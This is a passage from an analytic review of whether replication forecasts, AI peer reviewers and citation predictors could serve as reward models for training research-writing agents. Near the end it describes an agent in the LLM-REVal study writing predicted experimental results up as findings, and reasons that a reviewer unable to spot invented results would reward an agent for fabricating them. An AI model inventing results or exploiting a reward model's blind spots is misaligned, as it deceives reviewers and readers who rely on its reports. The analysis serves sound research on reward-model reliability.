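| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1 of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a contestant who answered 50% for every claim would have beaten every team. A preprint of the same name, covering the first two rounds, gives a median AUC of 0.53, barely above chance.

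The organisers then released the outcomes from round 1 as training data, and the forecasts in round 2 were much better. About 78% of the claims in the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom-rated fifth. The median AUC rose to 0.66 and the median accuracy to 63%. SCORE's human forecasters had a median AUC of 0.76, although on a different and much smaller set of claims.

All the team counts in the table use each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they slightly overstate how well the teams did. A score of 0.25 is also easy to achieve, since always answering "55%" would have passed in round 2.

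### Why the scores fell in round 3

The Brier score combines three things, and separating them helps to explain round 3. Group the claims by the forecast they received. Let $n_k$ of the $N$ claims receive the forecast $p_k$, let $o_k$ be the share of those that replicate, and let $\bar{o}$ be the share of all claims that replicate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

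Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always answering with the true overall replication rate, and it is highest when that rate is 50%. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims with different replication rates, and higher resolution lowers the score. Calibration error adds to the score when the stated probabilities differ from the observed rates.

For example, a predictor might give ten claims an 80% chance of replicating and ten others a 40% chance. If seven of the first group and three of the second replicate, the overall rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The groups' replication rates, 70% and 30%, are each 20 points from the overall rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Each forecast is 10 points too high, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22.

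In a second hypothetical field, where replication is less common, the same predictor again gives ten claims an 80% chance of replicating and ten claims a 40% chance, but only six of the first group and two of the second replicate. Uncertainty is 0.24 and resolution is still 0.04. The calibration error has grown to 0.2² = 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.24, no better than always answering 40%. Yet the predictor ranks claims as well as before, with an AUC of 0.70 in the first field and 0.71 in the second.

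Something similar probably happened in round 3. The claims in rounds 1 and 2 came from SCORE, and those in round 3 from a replication project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher. The drop in the replication rate alone would have moved some teams from passing to failing. For example, the constant answer of "55%" that passed in round 2 would have scored 0.257 in round 3 and failed.

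But a uniform error of nine percentage points adds only about 0.008 to the Brier score, and several teams did much worse. Their highest forecasts were the least reliable, and those claims replicated far less often than predicted. Ranking also got somewhat worse, with 61% of the top-rated fifth of claims replicating, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated fifth. Each fifth contains only about eight of the 41 claims, though, so part of the decline could be chance.

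The Center's announcements don't describe the best teams' methods, and the fuller analysis it promised for autumn 2026 had not appeared by early December. The improvement in round 2 may have come from better models or from 132 new training examples, which were drawn from the same programme as the test claims.

Before round 3, the Center for Open Science set a target for automated forecasts to be a workable way of evaluating research, which was to score consistently below 0.20. If half of all claims replicate and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meeting that target requires a resolution above 0.05. A predictor that split the claims in half would need a replication rate of at least about 72% in one half and at most about 28% in the other.

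### Too few replications to train on

The main obstacle is the shortage of labelled examples. Chakravorti and colleagues trained on 402 outcomes, of which 252 came from psychology, 99 from economics, six from political science, five from education and none from machine learning. The three rounds of the challenge add about 300 outcomes, again from the social, behavioural and health sciences.

The labels are also noisy. Altmejd and colleagues note that if replications detect a real effect 90% of the time, even someone who knows exactly which effects are real will mispredict the replication result for one real effect in ten. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like SCORE's and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded.

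In GRPO, overrating a whole field does no harm if all the drafts in a group belong to that field, but ranking errors still do. A predictor with an AUC of 0.66, the median in round 2, would reinforce the wrong draft in about 17 of every 50 pairs in which only one draft would replicate, compared with 12 for SCORE's human forecasters. Cautious forecasts like the bots' wouldn't reduce this harm, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

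A predictor's error across a whole field no longer cancels when the agent chooses its own topic, because drafts in the same group can then come from different fields. A predictor that learned its base rate in one field may overrate another by ten points. The agent would then be rewarded for moving into the overrated field, even if its work there was no more likely to replicate.

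## How well automated reviewers match human reviewers

Researchers who want to forecast replication have only a few hundred outcomes to learn from, but peer review provides many more. ICLR publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025. Developers can therefore train and test an automated reviewer on tens of thousands of decisions. These decisions are noisy, however, because one group of reviewers may accept a paper that another would have rejected.

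### Two committees for the same paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which has a similar standing to ICLR, has measured this noise twice. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. The two chairs had forecast 25% and 20%, and the median forecast on a public forecasting site was about 30%.

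The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they disagreed on 203 (23.0%). Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the first reviews. The 23.0% counts these as agreements, and the disagreement rate without them is 26.6%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same overall rate would have disagreed on about 35% of the 882. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, so a second run of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

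Much of this disagreement comes from differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence treat a review score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimate the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With leniency removed, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

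Committees agree least about which papers are the best. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks and other special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. A developer who wants an agent to write outstanding papers would therefore have an even less reliable outcome to forecast than one who only wants acceptable papers.

Authors don't forecast acceptance decisions well either. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted. The median estimate was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected ranked the rejected one as better about a third of the time.

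ICLR has never run such an experiment, but most tests of automated reviewers use its papers. Huang estimated from the spread of each paper's scores that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since Huang's method gives 21.9% for four reviewers per paper, the usual number at NeurIPS in 2021, while NeurIPS observed 26.6%.

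### The best possible predictor

To see what this noise does to a forecast, let $q$ be the chance that a randomly chosen committee would accept a given paper, and let $p$ be the forecast. The expected Brier score for that paper is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

A perfect predictor would forecast exactly $q$, making the first term zero. The second term would remain, because it comes from the luck of which committee gets the paper. Two independent committees disagree about the paper with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the second term is on average half the disagreement rate. For the 764 NeurIPS papers that authors didn't withdraw, the second term averages 0.133. Forecasting that group's overall acceptance rate, 26%, for every paper would give a Brier score of 0.194, so even a perfect predictor would lower that score by less than a third.

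Disagreement between committees also limits how accurate a predictor can be. A predictor gives one verdict per paper, so it must get one committee's decision wrong on each of the 203 papers where the two committees disagreed. Its accuracy over all 1,528 decisions therefore can't exceed 87%.

A second human committee predicts the first committee's decisions much less accurately than the best possible predictor would, because its own decisions are also noisy. Suppose 30% of papers are strong and have a 64% chance of acceptance by any committee, while the other 70% are weak and have a 10% chance. These made-up numbers reproduce the acceptance and disagreement rates of 2021. A predictor that could tell strong papers from weak ones would forecast a committee's decisions with a balanced accuracy of about 0.79, compared with about 0.66 for a second committee. An automated reviewer that performs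 as well as a human committee may therefore still be much less accurate than a better predictor could be.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Lu and colleagues built their Automated Reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini. The reviewer reads the PDF of a paper along with the NeurIPS guidelines. It then lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It produces five such reviews independently. Finally, the model weighs the reviews as a conference's area chair would and writes a meta-review with the final decision.

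Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training, and on 2025 papers, which postdate its training data. They compared the results with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, treating one committee's decisions as the truth and the other's as predictions. The false negative rate in the table is the share of accepted papers that the predictor would have rejected.

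| | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The Automated Reviewer does as well as a second committee in balanced accuracy, even on papers it can't have seen. Its score falls from 0.69 to 0.66 on those papers, but the difference is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably explain little of the result. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the human and automated figures come from different conferences.

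They also report that their reviewer beats people on the F1 score, by 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. F1 combines the share of conference-accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts with the share of the reviewer's acceptances that conferences also accepted. If error rates stay the same, the second share rises with the proportion of accepted papers in the test set. Conferences had accepted 44% of the 2025 test set, compared with 26% of the NeurIPS papers. With the same error rates on a set like the NeurIPS one, the Automated Reviewer's F1 would be about 0.50, leaving it almost no advantage over people.

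The human committee and the Automated Reviewer have very different error rates. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that a second committee accepted, but accepted only 17% of those that the second committee rejected. The Automated Reviewer rarely rejects a good paper but accepts about half of the bad ones.

That leniency does more damage as good papers become rarer. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which the conference would accept 100. The 2025 error rates would give the following results.

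| | Deserving papers accepted | Undeserving papers accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted papers that deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 83 of 100 | 468 of 900 | 551 | 15% |
| Human committee | 48 of 100 | 153 of 900 | 201 | 24% |

The Automated Reviewer would accept 55% of the papers. Only about 15% of those would be good, compared with 10% of all the papers. A stricter threshold would let fewer bad papers through but reject more of the good ones.

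The same errors would affect training. Suppose an agent writes four drafts for one prompt, none of which deserves acceptance, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the reviewer's errors are independent and its false positive rate is 0.52, it would accept some drafts and reject others in about 87% of such groups. GRPO would then reinforce the wrongly accepted drafts. At the human committee's false positive rate of 0.17, this would happen in about 52% of groups.

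### Four other comparisons

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers. Its scores serve as the reward for a second model that writes papers. CycleReviewer simulates several reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores. On the test papers, the team set aside one human reviewer at a time and measured how far that reviewer's score and CycleReviewer's score each were from the average of the remaining reviewers' scores.

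*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares the 21% of ICLR 2026's 75,800 official reviews that a detection program had labelled as AI-generated with the rest. The team also had AI agents write new reviews of 60 of the conference's papers.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) asked six language models to review 984 papers on language processing, using five prompts. About a third of the papers had been rejected.

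In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of these criticisms on whether they were correct, important, and backed by enough evidence from the reviewer.

| Test | AI reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues: average error in predicting the other reviewers' score, in points out of 10 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
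| Weng and colleagues: decisions predicted correctly | 74% | 75% |
| Baumann and colleagues: correlation with human scores | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Baumann and colleagues: AUC for acceptance | 0.710 | 0.822 |
| Hatzel and colleagues: correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kim and colleagues: criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported | 60% | 48% |

The AI reviewer is better than people in some rows, about equal in others, and clearly worse at predicting acceptance.

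### Why the results differ

Baumann and colleagues call a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores weak, while Hatzel and colleagues call their results comparable to human agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because human reviewers barely agree with each other. Hatzel and colleagues point out that human scores correlated at only 0.137 in a subsample of Baumann and colleagues' data. An AI reviewer can match that correlation even if its scores reflect little about the paper. If two people's scores correlate at 0.137, a predictor that perfectly captured what reviewers' scores have in common would correlate with one person's score at $\sqrt{0.137}$, or about 0.37.

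Neither correlation is precise. With 60 papers, the 95% interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.11 to 0.39. Hatzel and colleagues had many more papers, but they compared each AI score with the closest human score, which makes the AI look more accurate. Their correlation of 0.28 is also the average for the most consistent model, and results varied a lot with the prompt.

Measured agreement also depends on which papers are in the test. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.50 between its AI reviewer's scores and human scores on 50 rejected papers with official scores of 1 to 4 and 50 accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9. Leaving out borderline papers makes any reviewer look more reliable. An agent's drafts for the same prompt are likely to be much closer to each other in quality than those two groups are.

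In the table, CycleReviewer's error is about 21% below a single human reviewer's (27% in Weng and colleagues' text). But one person's score includes a lot of personal opinion, and averaging several reviewers' scores removes much of it. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, personal opinion and the quality that reviewers agree on contribute about equally to the variation in scores, so someone who gave every paper the average score would have about the same expected squared error as a real reviewer. CycleReviewer's squared error was 39% below the individual reviewers', so it has probably learned something about the papers, though doing better than an individual reviewer is not very hard.

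Hatzel and colleagues compared automated reviewers with a baseline that gave every paper a 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, and the baseline missed it by 0.68. Errors this large can come from scores that are too high or too low overall. Such an offset would cancel in GRPO, so the correlation with human scores is more useful for training.

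Baumann and colleagues' AUCs come from the largest comparison, which covers 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written official reviews. Human reviewers did clearly better, but part of the gap has little to do with judgement. Most reviews were human, so the human average usually drew on more reviews than the AI average. Area chairs also read both kinds before deciding and may have given less weight to those that looked machine-written. Reviewers had submitted the AI reviews under their own names and may have chosen the scores themselves, so these reviews weren't forecasts by an independent system.

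The result for *Nature* papers concerns a different skill, writing good criticisms. The best AI reviewer, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could open the paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. It met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper. The human's criticisms were more often correct (92.3% against 86.2%), but the AI raised more significant problems. AI reviewers using Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 53.1% and 50.2%, not significantly different from the best human.

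There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. Kim and colleagues limited the AI to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. They regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it also keeps out minor points, which lower a human reviewer's percentage. The AI's advantage also comes mainly from the significance ratings, which are the least reliable. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

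Even if AI reviewers' criticisms are as good as the study suggests, their verdicts on papers may be poor. An excellent paper and a poor one can each draw five valid objections, and the reviewer still has to judge how much those objections matter. All 82 papers in the study were eventually published, so it couldn't test whether the AI can tell good papers from bad. Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers tended to exaggerate minor issues. An agent could still use such criticisms to improve a draft, even if the same reviewer's score would be a poor reward.

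### AI reviewers resemble one another

AI reviewers agree with each other much more than human reviewers do. In a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49. This agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would make perfectly consistent but wrong decisions because both choose papers by the number of references.

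AI reviews of different papers also resemble each other more than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured how close the vectors were. Two reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.47 when people wrote them, 0.55 when Claude did and 0.65 when GPT-5.1 did. The gap was much smaller in the official ICLR reviews, at 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the others, perhaps because people had used various models and edited the results. The AI agents also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

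Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers share objections as well as wording. When they paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things that human reviewers commented on, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

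This similarity limits what a developer can gain by averaging several AI reviews. Let $c$ be the correlation of one AI score with a human score, and $\rho$ the correlation between two AI scores. If all the scores have the same variance, the average of $k$ AI scores correlates with the human score at

$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

With $c=0.15$ and $\rho=0.49$, five AI reviews reach 0.20, and adding more cannot raise this above 0.21. A single human review starts slightly lower, at 0.14, but five reach 0.25 and a very large number would approach 0.37. Human reviews are more independent of each other, so more of their individual errors cancel out. The five reviews in Lu and colleagues' system all come from one model, so they probably resemble each other more than reviews from different models do.

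Averaging reviews reduces random variation between runs. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open models three times on each paper with the same prompt, and for 40.5% of papers, at least one run gave a different score from the others. Averaging doesn't remove the preferences that all the reviews share, and these are the errors that training can exploit most reliably.

### Finding errors

An automated reviewer might match human scores and still miss errors that invalidate a paper. Teo, Yamada and colleagues at Sakana AI tested this in *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026). They gave several automated reviewers papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of errors, and checked whether the reviews mentioned the error. The reviewer from the 2024 version of The AI Scientist found 9.0% of the errors, or 13.7% if reviews that raised only a similar problem are included. Sakana's newer system,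 which reads a paper three times before writing a review, found 16.1%, or 26.1% with similar problems included.

Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, but the reviewers were designed for machine learning. Authors' explanations for withdrawing a paper were also sometimes vague, which made it harder to tell whether a reviewer's criticism matched them. Teo and colleagues therefore built a second test from 257 papers accepted at AI conferences. They used a language model to rewrite one passage at a time so that it contradicted the rest of the paper, and gave each reviewer four attempts. The new system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the best older system. Part of the improvement came from a better underlying model, since replacing the GPT model in one of the older systems with the new system's Claude model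 also raised its score considerably.

Automated reviewers are improving, at least at finding planted errors. The withdrawn papers are more like those a reward model would score, because their errors were real and their authors had missed them. If a reviewer misses three-quarters of such errors, an agent will usually get the same reward whether or not it avoids them. Teo and colleagues didn't measure how many of these errors a human reviewer would have found.

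### Papers written by AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from papers that people wrote. An automated reviewer used as a reward model would judge only the agent's papers, and there is little evidence of how well it matches human reviewers on those.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on unexpected and negative results in deep learning. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team hadn't withdrawn it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance.

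The team didn't edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the final three fitted the workshop's theme, that the right code had run without errors, and that the formatting was correct. Three typical outputs would probably have done worse. At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, three average papers would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, so one acceptance out of three is compatible with average or lower quality for that workshop. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

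Lu and colleagues also report that The AI Scientist's papers get better with newer language models and more computing time. They measured both trends with the Automated Reviewer, whose accuracy they had established on human papers. The trends are plausible, since newer models are better at coding and writing, but outside reviewers judged only three papers, too few to show how much of the rise in scores reflects better science.

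Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, made AI agents both the main authors and the reviewers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers. Baumann and colleagues report that scores from its AI reviewers tended to be too high and correlated with each other at 0.48 on average, almost the same as in their own simulation. Acceptance at such a conference can't serve as an independent check on an automated reviewer, because AI reviews helped decide it. Ordinary conferences may be starting to have the same problem. If a fifth of ICLR's reviews are AI-generated, a reward model could become better at predicting acceptance just because similar models now influence the decisions.

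*LLM-REVal* is the most direct comparison of human and AI papers. Li and colleagues took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had an AI agent write 100 more from the same keywords. To save time, the agent predicted experimental results instead of running the experiments, and wrote up the predictions as findings. Li and colleagues then had an AI reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 score all 200 papers, and they counted an average score of 6 or more as acceptance.

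The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. Among pairs of papers with the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher in 66% and the human paper in 26%. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same preference. Every AI paper passed within two rounds of revision in response to the AI reviews, while 5% of the human papers still failed after five rounds. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to writing style. Tone may also contribute, because human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, as papers on risks and biases often have, received lower scores.

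People didn't share the AI reviewer's preference for AI papers. Li and colleagues showed annotators the 15 pairs in which the reviewer had scored the AI paper furthest above the human paper. The annotators preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to establish that people prefer human papers, and choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps makes it more likely that the AI reviewer had misjudged them. Still, if its scores had matched what people value, the annotators should have clearly preferred the AI paper in most of these pairs.

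The 78% acceptance rate is more worrying than the preference. These papers reported experiments that nobody had run, so none of them deserved acceptance as research reports. Suppose a reviewer accepted 78% of an agent's undeserving papers and, like Lu and colleagues' reviewer, 83% of its deserving ones. If 10% of the agent's papers deserved acceptance, then 10.6% of the papers the reviewer accepted would deserve it, so the reviewer would barely help to identify the deserving papers.

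A reviewer's general preference for AI prose would mostly cancel in GRPO, because the agent writes all the drafts being compared. An inability to recognise invented results wouldn't cancel if the agent invents them in only some drafts. Suppose the agent runs the experiment for one draft and reports a real improvement of 1%, but skips the experiment for another and claims 8%. A reviewer that can't tell the difference will probably score the second draft higher, and GRPO will then make the agent more likely to invent results.

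## How well models predict citations, and what citations measure

Whether a conference accepts a paper depends heavily on which three or four people review it, while citations come from everyone who later works on the subject. Databases count citations for millions of papers, so a developer has far more citation counts to train on than reviews or replications. Two recent models predict citations much better than chance for published papers. It is less clear how well they would rank an agent's drafts, or whether papers with the qualities a developer wants are cited more.

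### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge, a model that predicts which of two papers has more citations, on 720,341 pairs of preprints. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same date, so the model can't succeed just by picking the older paper or the busier field. It is given both titles, abstracts and dates, and writes out its reasoning before choosing a paper. About 83% of the pairs are in physics and 10% in computer science.

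In one example, the judge compared a new algorithm for training language models with a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, reasoning that algorithms stay useful for longer than data methods, which change quickly.

The table gives the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model that Tong and colleagues used, before and after training. (Qwen3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

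| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Held-out papers, trained on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| ICLR papers, predicting review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention instead of citations | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

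The result for 2025 is the most important, because a language model may have learned in training which older papers became famous. Some of the 2025 papers appeared before Qwen3 was released, but the judge also scored 81.4% on 194 pairs from September to December, after the release, so memorization can't explain much of its success. The citation counts are from July 2026, though, when the 2025 papers were only about seven to 19 months old.

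The judge trained only on computer science improved in every other field, by three to seven points. This suggests that some of what attracts citations is common to several fields. The gain in biology was only nine pairs out of 160, which is too small to add much support.

Without any special training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the held-out papers, which is within the margin of error of the trained judge's 82.7%. In computer science it scored 87.5% against the judge's 83.5%, though it may have known which of the papers had become famous.

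Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge was relying on authors, institutions or topics. One test used 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer scientist as an author and came from the same subfield and quarter. The other used 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts, measured by comparing their vectors. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across the two tests and two sizes of Qwen3 model, so the judge must have learned more than which people and broad topics are popular. The evidence from the author test is weaker because Tong and colleagues excluded papers in their main test pool from it but don't mention excluding papers the judge had trained on.

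### What 82.7% means

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues show the judge every pair of papers in both orders and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0%.

A judge that ignores the order and chooses by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of the title, scores about 50%. Training can therefore raise the score a lot just by making the answers consistent. The smallest model in the study rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that gain probably came from more consistent answers.

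Let $s$ be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, and $i$ the share for which its answer depends on the order. Its accuracy when it sees each pair once, in a random order, is

$$s + \frac{i}{2}.$$

For Scientific Judge, $s$ is 82.7% and $i$ is at most 17.3%, so its accuracy is between 82.7% and 91.4%. For the untrained model, the range is 69.7% to 84.9%. The ranges overlap, so the scores alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgement. When the judge serves as a reward model, it compares each pair of ideas only once, and its inconsistent answers add noise to the reward.

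### Sorting ideas into five levels

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) criticises the use of pairs of papers because the label shows which paper was cited more, but not by how much. The two papers also pursue different goals, so a judge can rely on how popular a topic is or how an abstract phrases its results.

The reward model from Kale and colleagues instead takes one idea at a time as input. A language model first extracts a research goal and a description of the idea from each paper, leaving out the results, which makes the task more like judging a proposal. Kale and colleagues then divide the paper's citations by its age and assign the paper one of five levels: at most 0.32 citations a year, up to 5, up to 15, up to 40, and 40 or more.

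The model, built on Qwen3-8B, uses a method called CORN to take the order of the levels into account. It estimates the chance that a paper is above the first (lowest) level, then the chance that it is above the second if it is above the first, and so on. Suppose the four estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying them in turn gives a 90% chance of being above the first level, 72% above the second, 43% above the third and 13% above the fourth. Two of these exceed 50%, so the model puts the paper two levels above the first, in the third of the five levels.

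| Predictor | Exact level | Within one level | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kale and colleagues' reward model | 48.0% | 90.6% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 27.7% | 75.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 20.7% | 58.7% | 0.07 |
| Always answering "medium" | 20.7% | 62.0% | – |

The last row, calculated from the sizes of the levels, shows that 90.6% is less impressive than it sounds. The reward model is still clearly better than GPT-5, whose predictions for the most-cited papers were off by an average of 1.8 levels.

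The test makes the task easier in two ways. Kale and colleagues sampled the levels almost equally, so exceptional papers are far more common in the test than in the literature, and papers that differ greatly are easier to rank. They also split the papers at random rather than by date, so the model could learn which topics did well from papers published in the same years as the test papers.

Using one idea per paper also leaves part of their own criticism unanswered. The model is never given two ideas for the same goal with different citation counts, so it may be predicting citations largely from the goal. That would not help it compare an agent's drafts for one prompt, which all share a goal. Testing the model on goals alone would show how much of its accuracy comes from the ideas.

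The five levels have one advantage for training an agent. Drafts in the same level get the same reward, whereas Scientific Judge must choose between two ideas even when they are equally good.

### Large citation gaps make the task easier

Tong and colleagues left out pairs with similar citation counts. In the training pairs, the counts differ by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. In the main test, they differ by at least 32 citations and at least 50%. A pair with 100 and 70 citations could appear in training but not in the test. Leaving out close pairs is reasonable for labelling, since a small difference may be luck, but it makes the test easier.

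A simple model shows how much the gap matters. Suppose a predictor's scores correlate at $r$ with the logarithm of citations, and both follow a normal distribution. If two papers' log citations differ by $d$ standard deviations, the predictor ranks them correctly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $r = 0.5$, this gives:

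| Gap in log citations | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 89% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 54% |

Every row uses the same predictor. A predictor that is about 80% accurate on pairs with large citation gaps may be little better than chance on pairs with small ones. An agent's drafts for the same prompt probably have small gaps, whereas even the pairs that Tong and colleagues matched by topic had a median difference of 64 citations.

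### Citations and review scores

A paper's review scores poorly predict how many citations it will later receive. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 and compared their review scores with the logarithm of their citations. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scored of two random papers has more citations, assuming normal distributions.

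| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Higher-scored paper has more citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 | 52% |
| Likely impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 55% |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 58% |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 57% |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best ones. The contrast may partly come from selection, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The rejected group is also incomplete, since Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace 584 of the 1,264 rejected papers. But the reviewers did miss some very influential work, including a rejected paper with more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

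Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their opinion of the paper did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more certain about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use and cite. If so, a citation predictor could learn to give clearly written papers higher scores.

### Citations and replication

Highly cited papers may be less likely to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared the citations of 80 papers from three replication projects. The papers that failed to replicate received an average of 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded (Times Higher Education), or 153 more in total (Big Think). For papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the difference was 38 to 44 a year.

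These averages come from few papers. The figure for *Nature* and *Science* compares eight papers that failed to replicate with 13 that replicated, so a single failed paper with 300 extra citations a year would raise its group's average by 37.5. The blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) quotes Carol Ting's objection that a non-significant replication doesn't prove the original finding false. This is true, but randomly misclassifying papers as true or false would normally shrink a difference in citations rather than create one.

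*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, however, reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. Citations are probably at best uninformative about whether a finding will replicate, and a negative relationship is plausible but uncertain.

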